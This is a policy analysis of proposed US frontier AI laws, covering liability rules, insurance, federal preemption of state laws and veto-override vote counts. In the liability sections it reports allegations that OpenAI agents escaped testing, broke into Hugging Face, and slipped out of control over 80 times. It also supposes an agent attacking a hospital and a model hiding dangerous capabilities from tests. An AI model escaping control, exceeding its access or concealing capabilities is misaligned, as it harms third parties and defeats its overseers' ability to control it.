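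The main argument against licensing now is that officials lack a reliable test to base it on. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concluded that the most important requirements in OpenAI's proposed federal framework, including severe-risk evaluations and outside audits, relied on methods that do not yet exist. A license based on weak tests could delay useful models and still approve dangerous ones. Licensing would also favor companies that can afford a long review. The June executive order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing.

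A conditional license would avoid much of this problem. A developer could release a model without approval unless tests found a specified dangerous capability, such as giving substantial help with biological weapons. The developer would then need the regulator's consent, which would depend on the developer's safeguards. Officials would still need emergency powers, because tests would miss a dangerous capability that a model hid.

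A pause would go further by stopping development itself. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). A pause would give researchers time to improve their tests and would protect against models that are dangerous even before release. But a purely American pause would leave foreign developers free to continue, and it would be hard to define. Any limit on training compute would have to keep falling because training keeps getting more efficient, and inspectors would need to see inside the data centers. The nearest thing to a pause in the FRONTIER Act is an emergency order against development, which could stop one company from training one model for 90 days at a time.

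## Liability for harm

An emergency order can stop a model, but it doesn't compensate people the model has already hurt. They have to sue, mostly under state tort law, the largely court-made rules on who must pay for injuries. The prospect of paying also gives developers a reason to be careful, whether or not Congress passes a statute.

### What an injured person must prove

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers, and a patient dies because surgeons have to postpone an operation. To win a negligence claim against the model's developer, the family must prove that the developer owed the patient a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the death.

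Duty is the easiest of these to establish when someone dies, because anyone whose actions create a risk of physical injury normally has to take reasonable care. Duty is much harder to establish when the loss is only money. In 2019 California's Supreme Court refused to let businesses recover the income they lost when a gas leak drove residents out of the neighborhood, because the leak had not damaged the businesses' property. Shops that lost sales after an AI agent shut down a payment network could lose in court for the same reason.

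To prove breach, the family has to show what a reasonable developer would have done differently. The industry has few settled practices to compare with, and most of the evidence is in the developer's files. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued for defamation after ChatGPT invented an embezzlement accusation against him. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because the host had not shown what a more careful company would have done.

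Causation is hardest to establish when a user does the harm with a model's help. If a criminal used the model to write the attack code, the developer would argue that the criminal could have got the code elsewhere, and that a deliberate crime caused the death, though the second argument is weaker if the crime was foreseeable. If the agent attacked the hospital without instructions, there is no criminal to blame, but the developer could still argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent did, or that the customer was at fault for giving it too much access.

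The family could also sue under product liability law, which in principle makes the maker of a defective product pay however careful it was. But many states require proof that a safer design was available, which brings back much of the difficulty of proving negligence. An expert would have to show that different training or safeguards would have prevented the attack without making the model much less useful.

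The model must also count as a product. Courts have often treated software as a service, and they have been reluctant to apply product law to ideas. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two mushroom pickers who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia. Product law may apply more easily to an agent that runs code, which resembles a machine, than to a chatbot's answer, which resembles a passage in a book. A model that escapes during testing raises a further problem, because its developer has not yet sold it to anyone.

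### The suits so far

Most of the early cases concern chatbots and vulnerable users. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide sued the company behind the Character.AI chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as missing age checks, but not for claims about the ideas the chatbot expressed. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and several others, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

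The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI in August 2025, and the company responded that he had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms of use. In December 2025, the estate of a Connecticut woman sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced the delusions of the son who killed her. The second case is closer to a frontier catastrophe, where most victims would never have used the model or accepted its terms.

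California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in, which Attorney General Rob Bonta filed on 16 November 2026, relies instead on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, so the state does not have to prove that OpenAI injured a particular person. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public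 nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). The court has not yet ruled on any of these allegations.

The penalties at stake are small. The state wants $2,500 for each proven violation, and the attack involved about 700 agents, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). If the court counted each agent as one violation, the penalty would be $1.75 million. An injunction could matter far more, because it could change how OpenAI tests its models. But judges disagree about how far nuisance law extends. Paint companies agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million after California courts held them responsible for lead paint, while Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a large opioid judgment in 2021.

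The suit also shows how hard it is to get evidence. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of stonewalling his investigation. The complaint alleges that the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. A family with one lawyer could get court-ordered disclosure only if its case survived long enough to reach that stage.

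### A federal right to sue

Congress could leave liability for harm to state courts or write its own rules. On 30 September 2026, senators of both parties pressed for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Trahan followed a week later with a draft called the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Democrats are preparing bills on liability and other subjects for the new Congress, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

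The most developed bill is the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), by Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley. It would settle the product question by defining every AI system as a product. A claimant could win by proving any one of the following:

- the developer did not take reasonable care in designing the system;
- it did not take reasonable care in giving instructions or warnings;
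- the system did not match an express promise;
- the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when the developer sold or distributed it, in which case the developer is liable even if it took all possible care.

The bill would also make defects easier to prove. A court could infer a defect without proof of a specific fault if the incident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause. The definition of design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer could not easily argue that a surprising ability was not part of its product. Breaking a safety regulation would automatically make a product defective, but complying would not be a complete defense. Developers could not use contracts to waive these rights.

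A company that uses someone else's model would normally be liable only if it substantially modified or intentionally misused the model. But it would be liable in the developer's place if the developer was insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction, so victims would have someone to sue over a foreign open-weight model. The bill would override state law only where the two conflict, according to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. It would also apply to harm that happened before enactment, which might be unfair to defendants, according to the National Law Review.

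The bill covers harm from chatbots better than harm from escaped agents. Its strict liability rule depends on a defect "at the time of sale or distribution", so it would probably not cover a model being tested. Hugging Face might not be able to sue under the bill at all, because the bill gives that right to attorneys general and to an "individual" or class of individuals, and courts normally read "individual" as a human being. The section on developers is headed "harm to business or consumer", so this looks like an oversight, which Congress could correct by changing one word.

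### Strict liability and safe harbors

In *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, proposes a stricter rule for fewer companies. Courts would treat catastrophic harm from a frontier model the way they treat harm from blasting or storing explosives. Victims would have to prove that the model caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless or the model defective. The rule would apply after 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure, either in one event or over 12 months. A developer could not argue in its defense that the model had acted on its own. A developer that released a model's weights would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

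This rule would remove the dispute over breach, but not the one over causation. It would also create a sharp cutoff at 100 victims, so the families of 99 would have to use ordinary tort law. Because it uses the 10^26 compute threshold, it would not cover many of the efficient models that the FRONTIER Act also leaves out.

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, uses nearly the same thresholds to limit liability instead. It would protect a developer from liability for harm above 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, if the developer had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. OpenAI supported the bill in April 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). A developer that published the reports and was careless but not reckless would therefore be liable only for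 harm below those thresholds.

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the narrower RISE Act in 2025. It would protect AI developers from claims over errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products at work, provided the developers publish documentation of their models. Claims for fraud and knowing misrepresentation would still be allowed, according to the text on Congress.wiki. A safe harbor like this gives companies certainty, and it can reward good practice if its conditions are demanding, but publishing documentation is not demanding. A better safe harbor would protect only developers that had adopted the precautions an independent assessor recommended.

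### What the FRONTIER Act does

The July text before the U.S. House of Representatives mostly leaves liability to the states.

| Option | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|
| Leave state tort law in place | Yes; section 9(c)(1) preserves generally applicable state laws |
| Federal right to sue for damages | Only against an IVO, for willful misconduct: section 5(q)(2) |
| Strict liability | None |
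| Safe harbor | None for developers; section 5(q)(1) gives IVOs broad immunity |
| Compulsory insurance | None |
| Damages cap | None |

Victims do not receive the penalties in sections 4(j) and 5(p), but the act could still help them indirectly. A court might treat a developer's failure to follow its published framework as evidence of negligence, and the auditors' records would show what managers knew.

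The immunity for IVOs is too broad. A victim would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases, and could sue only over death or serious physical injury. If an IVO took a bribe to approve a model that then destroyed a utility's equipment, the utility could not recover damages from the IVO. The definition of willful misconduct comes from a law that shields makers of emergency vaccines. Some protection is reasonable, because no small auditor could survive a claim for billions of dollars. Congress could instead cap an IVO's liability at a multiple of its fees, with no cap for fraud.

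### When a developer cannot pay

Even if victims win every lawsuit, they can't recover more than the defendant can pay. Lawyers call a defendant that can't pay the full damages "judgment-proof". Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $50 billion in harm. The expected cost is 0.001 × $50 billion, or $50 million a year. If the developer can pay only $10 billion before going bankrupt, its expected cost is 0.001 × $10 billion, or $10 million a year. Victims or taxpayers bear the other $40 million.

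Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million a year and halves the risk. It is worth buying because it prevents $25 million a year in expected harm. But it saves the developer only $5 million, so a developer that cares only about profit would not buy it. A start-up with $50 million in assets would have even less reason to buy it, because its expected cost from the risk is $50,000 a year.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has proposed two remedies in addition to strict liability. His paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes that legislatures require insurance for training and deploying advanced models. If the developer had to insure the full $50 billion, a fair premium would be at least $50 million a year. Halving the risk would cut the premium by about $25 million, so the safeguard would pay for itself. In a more recent version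 of the proposal, which Harvard (2026) advertised as a talk, the required coverage would rise with a model's dangerous capabilities.

His other remedy is punitive damages for near misses, cases where a model causes harm that the developer can afford to compensate but that could easily have been catastrophic. Suppose the same weakness has a 5% chance each year of causing a $10 million accident. To make up the missing $40 million in expected cost, a court would have to award $40 million ÷ 0.05, or $800 million, in punitive damages for each accident, which the developer could pay. Weil would put part of the money into an AI safety fund.

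The table leaves out the ordinary damages for the small accidents and assumes that the safeguard halves those accidents too.

| Rule | Developer's expected cost per year | Saving from the $20 million safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Liability capped at $1 billion | $1 million | $0.5 million |
| Ordinary liability, $10 billion in assets | $10 million | $5 million |
| Compulsory insurance for $50 billion | $50 million | $25 million |
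| Near-miss damages of $800 million | $50 million | $25 million |

Both remedies would be hard to put into practice. Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes on which to base premiums, and they may refuse to sell $50 billion of cover. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from business policies. One model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires each large nuclear reactor to have $500 million of private insurance and the operators together to cover further losses up to about $16 billion. Their liability ends there, and Congress decides what to do about the rest. A similar pool for AI would give each developer a stake in the others' safety, but $16 billion is less than a third of the loss in the example.

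Near-miss damages could violate due process. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that punitive damages of ten or more times the victim's compensation will rarely satisfy due process, and the award in the example is 80 times the compensation. The Court has sometimes also considered the harm a defendant's conduct could have caused, so such an award might survive, but Congress could not guarantee that it would.

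A developer could also pay for measures that prevent small accidents but do nothing to prevent a related catastrophe. In a LessWrong discussion, *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil agreed that this was a danger and replied that courts should award the most damages when preventing the small harm would also do most to prevent the large one. That rule is sensible, but a jury would have to estimate how closely an accident was connected to a disaster that never happened.

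### Whether liability could replace regulation

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argued that liability directly addresses the main problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them. A regulator has to know which precautions work, while a developer that expects to pay for the harm can choose its own, and it knows its models better than any official does. Weil was responding to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who thought tort law should mostly fill gaps until regulation was in place. Another advantage of private suits is that they do not depend on the President's willingness to enforce a law.

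But liability influences a company only to the extent that its managers believe the danger is real. If they estimate the risk in the example at one in a million, they will calculate an expected cost of at most $50,000 a year. AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) discusses this problem. Compulsory insurance would help, because the insurer's estimate of the risk would then matter more than the managers'.

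Liability also comes too late for the worst cases. Lawsuits take years, and after a large enough catastrophe there might be no solvent defendant or no working court. Weil accepts part of this objection. In an essay for LawAI, a legal research institute, he wrote that liability works poorly for uninsurable risks that are likely to come without warning. It also cannot make a leading developer pay for pushing its rivals into a race. Testing and emergency powers address dangers before anyone is hurt, so a law that relied on liability alone would be weakest against the catastrophes that frontier bills are meant to prevent. Liability is better suited to the smaller, more frequent harms that those bills leave out.

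The industry's main objection is that lawsuits would slow innovation and ruin small developers. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argued that the AI LEAD Act would set back American AI and the economy. The objection has some basis, since Cessna stopped making small piston aircraft in 1986, blaming lawsuits, and resumed after a 1994 law restricted suits over older planes. But W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore's *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993) found that moderate liability costs were associated with more research spending by manufacturers, and only very high costs with less.

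The concern about small developers applies most to the AI LEAD Act, which has no size threshold and covers almost any software that uses machine learning. A two-person company could face the same claims as Google with far less money for lawyers. The Future of Life Institute's version exempts start-ups, universities and businesses that only use a model. It would also void contracts that make those businesses cover a frontier developer's liability, so many small companies would face less legal risk than they do today.

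## Federal law and state law

California, New York and Illinois enacted frontier AI laws before Congress did, so a federal statute would have to settle what happens to those laws. Under the Constitution, a valid federal law preempts, or overrides, state laws that conflict with it, and Congress can also preempt state law by forbidding states to regulate a subject.

A federal law might require developers to report a break-in within 72 hours. If that requirement is a floor, a state can still require a report within 24 hours. If it is a ceiling, no state can require more than the federal law does. A moratorium forbids state rules before federal ones exist, so developers would not have to report break-ins until Congress acts again.

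### What the three state laws require

The three laws are similar. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, all three require large developers to publish a frontier AI framework, and require frontier developers to publish a report on each new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. The table lists the main differences and the likely effect of the preemption clause in the July text of the FRONTIER Act.

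| Duty | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | Under the July clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Yes | Yes | From 2028 | States could not require publication |
| Report on each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Displaced |
| Incident reports | Yes | Yes | Yes | Displaced |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | From 2028 | Displaced |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes | Probably stands |
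| Filing of ownership details | No | Yes | Yes | Probably stands |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations | Remains only for duties that stand |

California's law took effect in January 2026, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois also requires large developers to send summaries of their risk assessments to the state, normally every three months, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Virginia has enacted a law that only requires officials to study the idea of independent verification organizations, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

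Developers sell the same models everywhere, so these laws already influence what they do in the other 47 states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) called the result a de facto national standard. A federal floor would therefore add little by repeating the states' disclosure duties. It would mainly add powers that no state law on the list contains, such as emergency orders and outside assessment of whether a developer's safeguards are good enough.

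### The federal attempts at preemption

In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws, later cut to five years. The Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. Trump then tried to get a similar result without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he told the Attorney General to create a task force to sue states whose AI laws were more than "minimally burdensome", and told the Commerce Department to list those laws. He also threatened to withhold broadband grants and other federal money. By mid-June 2026 there was no sign that the administration had sued a state over an AI law or withheld funds under the order, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

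An executive order cannot override a state law, so the task force would have to persuade a court that the law is already invalid. It could argue that the law burdens interstate commerce. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farmers who had to change their methods were in other states. SB 53 looks easier to defend, because it treats Californian and outside developers alike and several of the largest are Californian. A developer could also argue that forced publication violates the First Amendment, but if it won, the ruling would endanger a federal disclosure law too.

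Pressure on legislators has worked better in at least one case. The White House called a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House, "unfixable", and it died in the state senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported that Fiefia then ousted a sitting state senator. In Illinois, SB 315 passed with nearly unanimous support from both parties.

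Obernolte and Trahan's June discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would have combined preemption with federal duties. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development meant what a developer did before deployment, so the draft would have displaced state rules written specifically for models that a company uses only internally. States could still have regulated what happened after deployment.

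That boundary is hard to apply. A state could tell companies how to offer chatbots to children, but a rule that made them retrain the model might count as regulating development. A document from Trahan's office acknowledged that the draft would displace a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarking, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The document described the three frontier laws as "federalized", although the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

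The July FRONTIER Act would preempt state law on fewer subjects than the June draft, and it drops that draft's three-year limit, which press reports sometimes attribute to the bill. It would preempt state law on disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. States would keep laws that do not target AI developers, rules for companies and people that use AI, protections for minors, and control over their own purchasing. Under the revision that Trahan summarized in November, federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed.

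### The July clause applied to the Illinois audit

The July text before the U.S. House of Representatives forbids states to "adopt or enforce" any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in the three subject areas. Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted report. The House text would bar Illinois from enforcing that requirement, because the audit falls within a covered subject area and none of the exceptions fits a law designed to target AI developers.

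The outcome depends on the word "new", which the bill does not define. If it means obligations that a state creates after the federal act, the Illinois audit survives, because Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. If it means obligations beyond those in the federal act, the part of the audit that duplicates the federal compliance audit might survive. The sponsors intend neither result, since the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 315, SB 53 and the RAISE Act as the clause's targets. The word "enforce" also supports that reading. But courts give more weight to a statute's text than to its sponsors' summary, and developers and states could litigate this for years. Deleting "new" would settle the question by making the federal act a ceiling on state obligations.

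Elsewhere the clause is broader than its headings suggest. The federal duties apply to frontier models, but the clause protects developers of any AI model. If a model fell below the compute threshold, the federal act would not require incident reports about it, and no state could require them either. The clause also covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" without limiting them to catastrophic ones. A state that required developers of medical chatbots to report dangerous dosage errors could lose in court. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* warns that the clause could affect safety laws for patients and consumers, probably because of drafting problems like this. Congress could narrow the clause by replacing "AI model" with "frontier model" throughout, though efficient models that fall below the threshold would then be left to the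 states alone.

The clause also leaves gaps that its industry supporters may not like. It covers only disclosures, audits and incident reports, but California requires a large developer to follow its own framework as well as publish it. California could argue that the duty to follow the framework still stands. A state law requiring a shutdown mechanism would also fall outside the three subjects, so it would survive unless a court found that it conflicted with the federal scheme.

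### The gap between preemption and federal rules

ARI's strongest objection is about timing. Preemption would begin as soon as the bill became law, while the federal replacements would take much longer. Suppose a President signed it on 1 July 2027:

- On that day, California and New York could no longer make large developers publish frameworks.
- On 1 January 2028, the Illinois audit requirement would have started.
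- On 1 July 2028, federal frameworks and compliance audits would fall due.
- In about July 2029, the first IVO reports could arrive, if the Commerce Department met every deadline.

For the first year, large developers would be required to publish less than they are now, so in this respect the ceiling would work like a short moratorium. The moratorium would last longer if the administration was slow to issue rules, and it could become permanent if a court struck down the federal duties but left the preemption clause in force. *Congress moves at tech pace* called it "a bold bet" to replace named state laws with a federal version that might not survive court review. The bill could remove that risk by ending preemption whenever the duties end.

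The June draft handled one part of this better, because its preemption clause and its section on IVOs would both have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. The states would have regained their powers when the federal assessments stopped.

### The case for one national rule

Supporters of a ceiling argue that consistent national standards reduce fragmentation and help innovation, as American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* puts it. Each new state law brings its own definitions, forms and enforcement office. A small state's law can also affect a model sold nationwide, so Texans may live under rules made by legislators they cannot vote for. The *Ross* decision makes courts unlikely to solve this problem, which is a good reason for Congress to consider it.

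The evidence on cost is much weaker. Only California's law was in force in 2026, and there is no good measurement of what developers have spent to comply with it. Supporters of preemption often cite estimates for privacy laws instead. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, estimated in 2022 that fifty different state privacy laws could cost the economy more than $1 trillion over ten years. But that was a projection, and privacy laws cover far more businesses than the frontier laws, which apply to a handful of very rich companies.

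The frontier laws are also unusually easy to comply with together. Developers can satisfy many of the Illinois disclosure rules with the system cards they already publish, according to Cooley. Where reporting deadlines differ, a company can follow the shortest one everywhere.

If complying with each state law cost a very large developer $5 million a year (an invented figure), complying with three would cost $15 million. That is less than 0.5% of the $3.3 billion or more that such a company spends on AI each year. If all fifty states passed laws so different that the company could reuse none of its compliance work, the cost would be $250 million, or about 7.5%. The patchwork argument is therefore mainly a prediction about future laws. It deserves some weight because more states are introducing AI bills each year, but the three existing laws suggest that state requirements are converging.

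Trump's main argument is competition with China. He considers it too risky to let states complicate the rules for an industry spending trillions of dollars. A state law that delayed releases could shrink American companies' lead. The three existing state laws mostly require companies to publish and report information, and American developers released several record-setting models in the year after SB 53 took effect. There was no obvious slowdown, though the law may still have burdened developers.

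### The case for state laws

Three states passed frontier AI laws within about a year, while Congress passed none. The state laws have also given Congress ideas to copy. The June draft closely followed their provisions on frameworks and model reports, and the July text has the same deadline for reporting incidents as New York and Illinois. Illinois will also test compulsory audits before any federal audit could begin, unless Congress blocks the requirement.

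Comparing three nearly identical state laws reveals little about which approach works best, and state offices have neither classified intelligence nor the staff to test a frontier model. Illinois lets only its attorney general enforce SB 315, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), so the law's effect could depend on one official's priorities.

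State law is most valuable if the federal government fails to carry out its own statute. A President who opposed the statute could leave the Under Secretary's post vacant or take years to issue the rules. California could still fine a developer that broke SB 53 if the federal law were a floor, but under a ceiling it would have to rely on whatever part of the federal law its attorney general could enforce. California has already shown some willingness to act alone by suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. That suit relies on general laws, which the July text preserves, but those laws do not require a developer to publish a framework or hire an auditor.

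### What preemption can buy

Preemption of state law is the most valuable concession that supporters of regulation can offer opponents. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the White House asked Congress for preemption in its national policy framework and has been skeptical of strict requirements on companies. Without preemption, a federal safety law would add another regulator for the industry without removing any existing ones.

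But each concession loses votes elsewhere. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the June draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups even though it offered broad preemption. ARI ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to drop the idea. Its president, Brad Carson, said the draft would turn a floor into "a federal ceiling". Rep. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, also objected, calling preemption a "non-starter".

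Narrowing the clause won the support of some critics. The consumer group Public Knowledge criticized the June draft but supports the FRONTIER Act, and Trahan attributes the group's support to changes her office made in response, according to a press release on Capitol Releases.

| Version | Effect on state laws | Support it helps to win | Support it puts at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium | Blocks most AI laws, with no federal replacement | White House, much of the industry | Almost the whole Senate |
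| June 2026 draft | Blocks laws on model development for three years | Republicans who want a national standard | Safety groups, many Democrats, Republicans such as Roy |
| July 2026 bill | Blocks three subjects, with no time limit | Some consumer groups, while keeping Republican sponsors | ARI and others who object to the timing |
| Trahan's November revision | Leaves stricter laws in place | Democrats and Republicans who defend state authority | White House, industry, possibly Obernolte |

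With Democratic majorities from January 2027, Trahan's floor will be easier to pass by a simple majority. But the floor takes away the best reason Trump might have to sign the bill.

A conditional ceiling might keep the support of more people in both groups. Federal law would displace a state duty only once the matching federal duty was in operation, and the state duty would revive if the federal one lapsed. An administration that wanted to end the Illinois audit would therefore have a reason to get federal audits running. The statute would need an objective test of whether the federal duty was in operation, such as a fixed number of completed audits, because an official who could simply certify this might do so immediately.

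## The votes needed to override a veto, and the record of past attempts

In the new Congress, Democrats could pass a bill with a federal floor through the House without Republican votes. But they would need about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to enact it over President Trump's veto. Trump has issued 12 vetoes across his two terms, and Congress has overridden one.

### How a bill reaches the President

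A simple majority can pass a bill in the House. In the Senate, opponents can keep a debate going until the chamber votes for cloture, which takes three-fifths of all senators in office, normally 60. An absent senator therefore has the same effect as a vote against cloture. On 30 September 2026, senators voted 57 to 43 for cloture on a bill about who should pay for grid upgrades that serve very large electricity users, such as data centers, and the bill did not advance, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Votes 119th Congress* (2026). Democrats will have 56 seats in the new Senate, so they will need four Republicans for cloture.

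Article I, Section 7 of the Constitution gives the President ten days to act on a bill, not counting Sundays. If Congress sent Trump a bill on Monday 1 March 2027, he would have until the end of Friday 12 March to sign it or veto it by returning it with his objections. If he did neither, it would become law without his signature. *The new battle for Congress* (Lotz, 2026) suggests that the administration might quietly let some bills become law this way if its veto threats lose their force.

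If Congress adjourns for good before the president's ten days to act are up, a bill he has neither signed nor returned dies. This is called a pocket veto, and Congress cannot override it. The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so Trump could pocket-veto any bill that reached him after 22 December 2026, or earlier if Congress adjourned sooner. Presidents have sometimes claimed the same power during shorter breaks, and Congress has disputed it. Supporters of a bill in the new Congress can avoid the problem by sending it to the president before the last weeks of 2028.

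### How an override vote works

A vetoed bill goes back to the chamber where it started. The FRONTIER Act began as a House bill, so the House would vote first if Congress passed it under a House number. If the House fell short, the bill would die without a Senate vote. An override needs two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber, with a quorum present. Each chamber must record its vote, and members who vote "present" do not count toward the total, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Veto Override Procedure in the House and Senate* (2026).

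The House normally votes on an override soon after a veto, but a majority can postpone the vote to a chosen day or send the bill to a committee. A Democratic majority that was ten votes short could therefore wait, perhaps until another serious incident changed some minds. It would get only one vote, because the House cannot reconsider an override vote, though the Senate can reconsider a failed one. Senate debate on an override can go on indefinitely unless senators agree to a time limit or vote for cloture, but a bill with 67 supporters has more than enough votes for cloture.

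Supporters might also consider which chamber the bill should start in, because a vetoed bill returns to that chamber first. The Senate looks like the harder test, since they need about 25% of its Republicans, compared with about 17% of House Republicans. If the bill starts in the House, an override there would put public pressure on undecided senators. If it starts in the Senate and the override fails, House Republicans would not have to vote on the veto.

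### The arithmetic for the 120th Congress

Democrats had won 260 House seats by 4 December, with two races undecided (Lee, 2026, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*). Republicans have at least 173. Both undecided seats are in Louisiana, which holds its runoffs in December (ABC News, 2026, *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 259 seats*). In the Senate, Democrats and the independents who sit with them will have 56 seats and Republicans 44.

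If all 435 representatives and 100 senators vote, two-thirds is 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate. Attendance is rarely perfect, so it is more useful to remember that an override succeeds when there are at least twice as many yes votes as no votes. Let *D* be the number of Democrats who vote, *R* the number of Republicans who vote, and *d* the number of Democrats who vote no. The number of Republican yes votes needed is:

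(2*R* − *D*) ÷ 3 + *d*, rounded up to a whole number.

For the House, with everyone voting and Republicans holding both Louisiana seats, that is (350 − 260) ÷ 3, or 30. For the Senate, it is (88 − 56) ÷ 3, or 10.67, which rounds up to 11. Every row of the table except the second assumes that Republicans win both open House seats.

| Situation | House Republicans needed | Senate Republicans needed |
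|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes, no Democratic defections | 30 of 175 | 11 of 44 |
| The same, but Democrats win both Louisiana seats | 28 of 173 | 11 of 44 |
| 20 House Republicans and 5 Republican senators are absent | 17 of 155 | 8 of 39 |
| 10 House Democrats and 2 Democratic senators are absent | 34 of 175 | 12 of 44 |
| 10 House Democrats and 2 Democratic senators vote no | 40 of 175 | 13 of 44 |

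Supporters need another Republican vote for every Democrat who votes no, which limits what they can gain from concessions. If adding preemption won over 15 House Republicans but lost 20 Democrats, the bill would be five votes further from an override.

Any Republicans who like the bill but fear a recorded vote against Trump could help by staying away or voting "present". Every three who did so would reduce the number of yes votes needed by two. An override could succeed without any Republican yes votes if 45 House Republicans and 16 Republican senators did not vote. That won't happen on a bill this prominent, but smaller numbers could matter. In July 2019, fewer than 90 senators voted on each of three attempts to override Trump's vetoes of resolutions against arms sales, so 56 to 58 yes votes would have been enough.

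Trump's task is easier because he has to win in only one chamber. According to a Congressional Research Service report from 2000, a president needs at least one more than a third of a quorum in either the House or the Senate, which would be 18 senators if only 51 were present. With full attendance, Trump needs 34 senators or 146 representatives. He could lose ten of his party's 44 senators and still block the bill.

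### The veto pivot

The seat count doesn't show what a bill could contain and still attract the Republicans Democrats need. In *Pivotal Politics* (1998), the political scientist Keith Krehbiel approached this problem by ranking legislators along a line by the policy each would like best and asking whose vote decides the outcome. If Trump opposes any new restriction on developers, the deciding vote belongs to the veto pivot, the legislator who completes the two-thirds majority. Assuming every Democrat supports the bill, it has to satisfy two veto pivots, who would be the eleventh most willing Republican in the new Senate and the thirtieth most willing in the House.

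Suppose strictness runs from 0 (current law) to 10 (a license for every frontier model). In Krehbiel's model, legislators vote for a bill if it is closer to what they want than current law is. A senator whose ideal law is at 2.5 would vote for any bill below 5, because a bill at 5 is as far from 2.5 as current law is.

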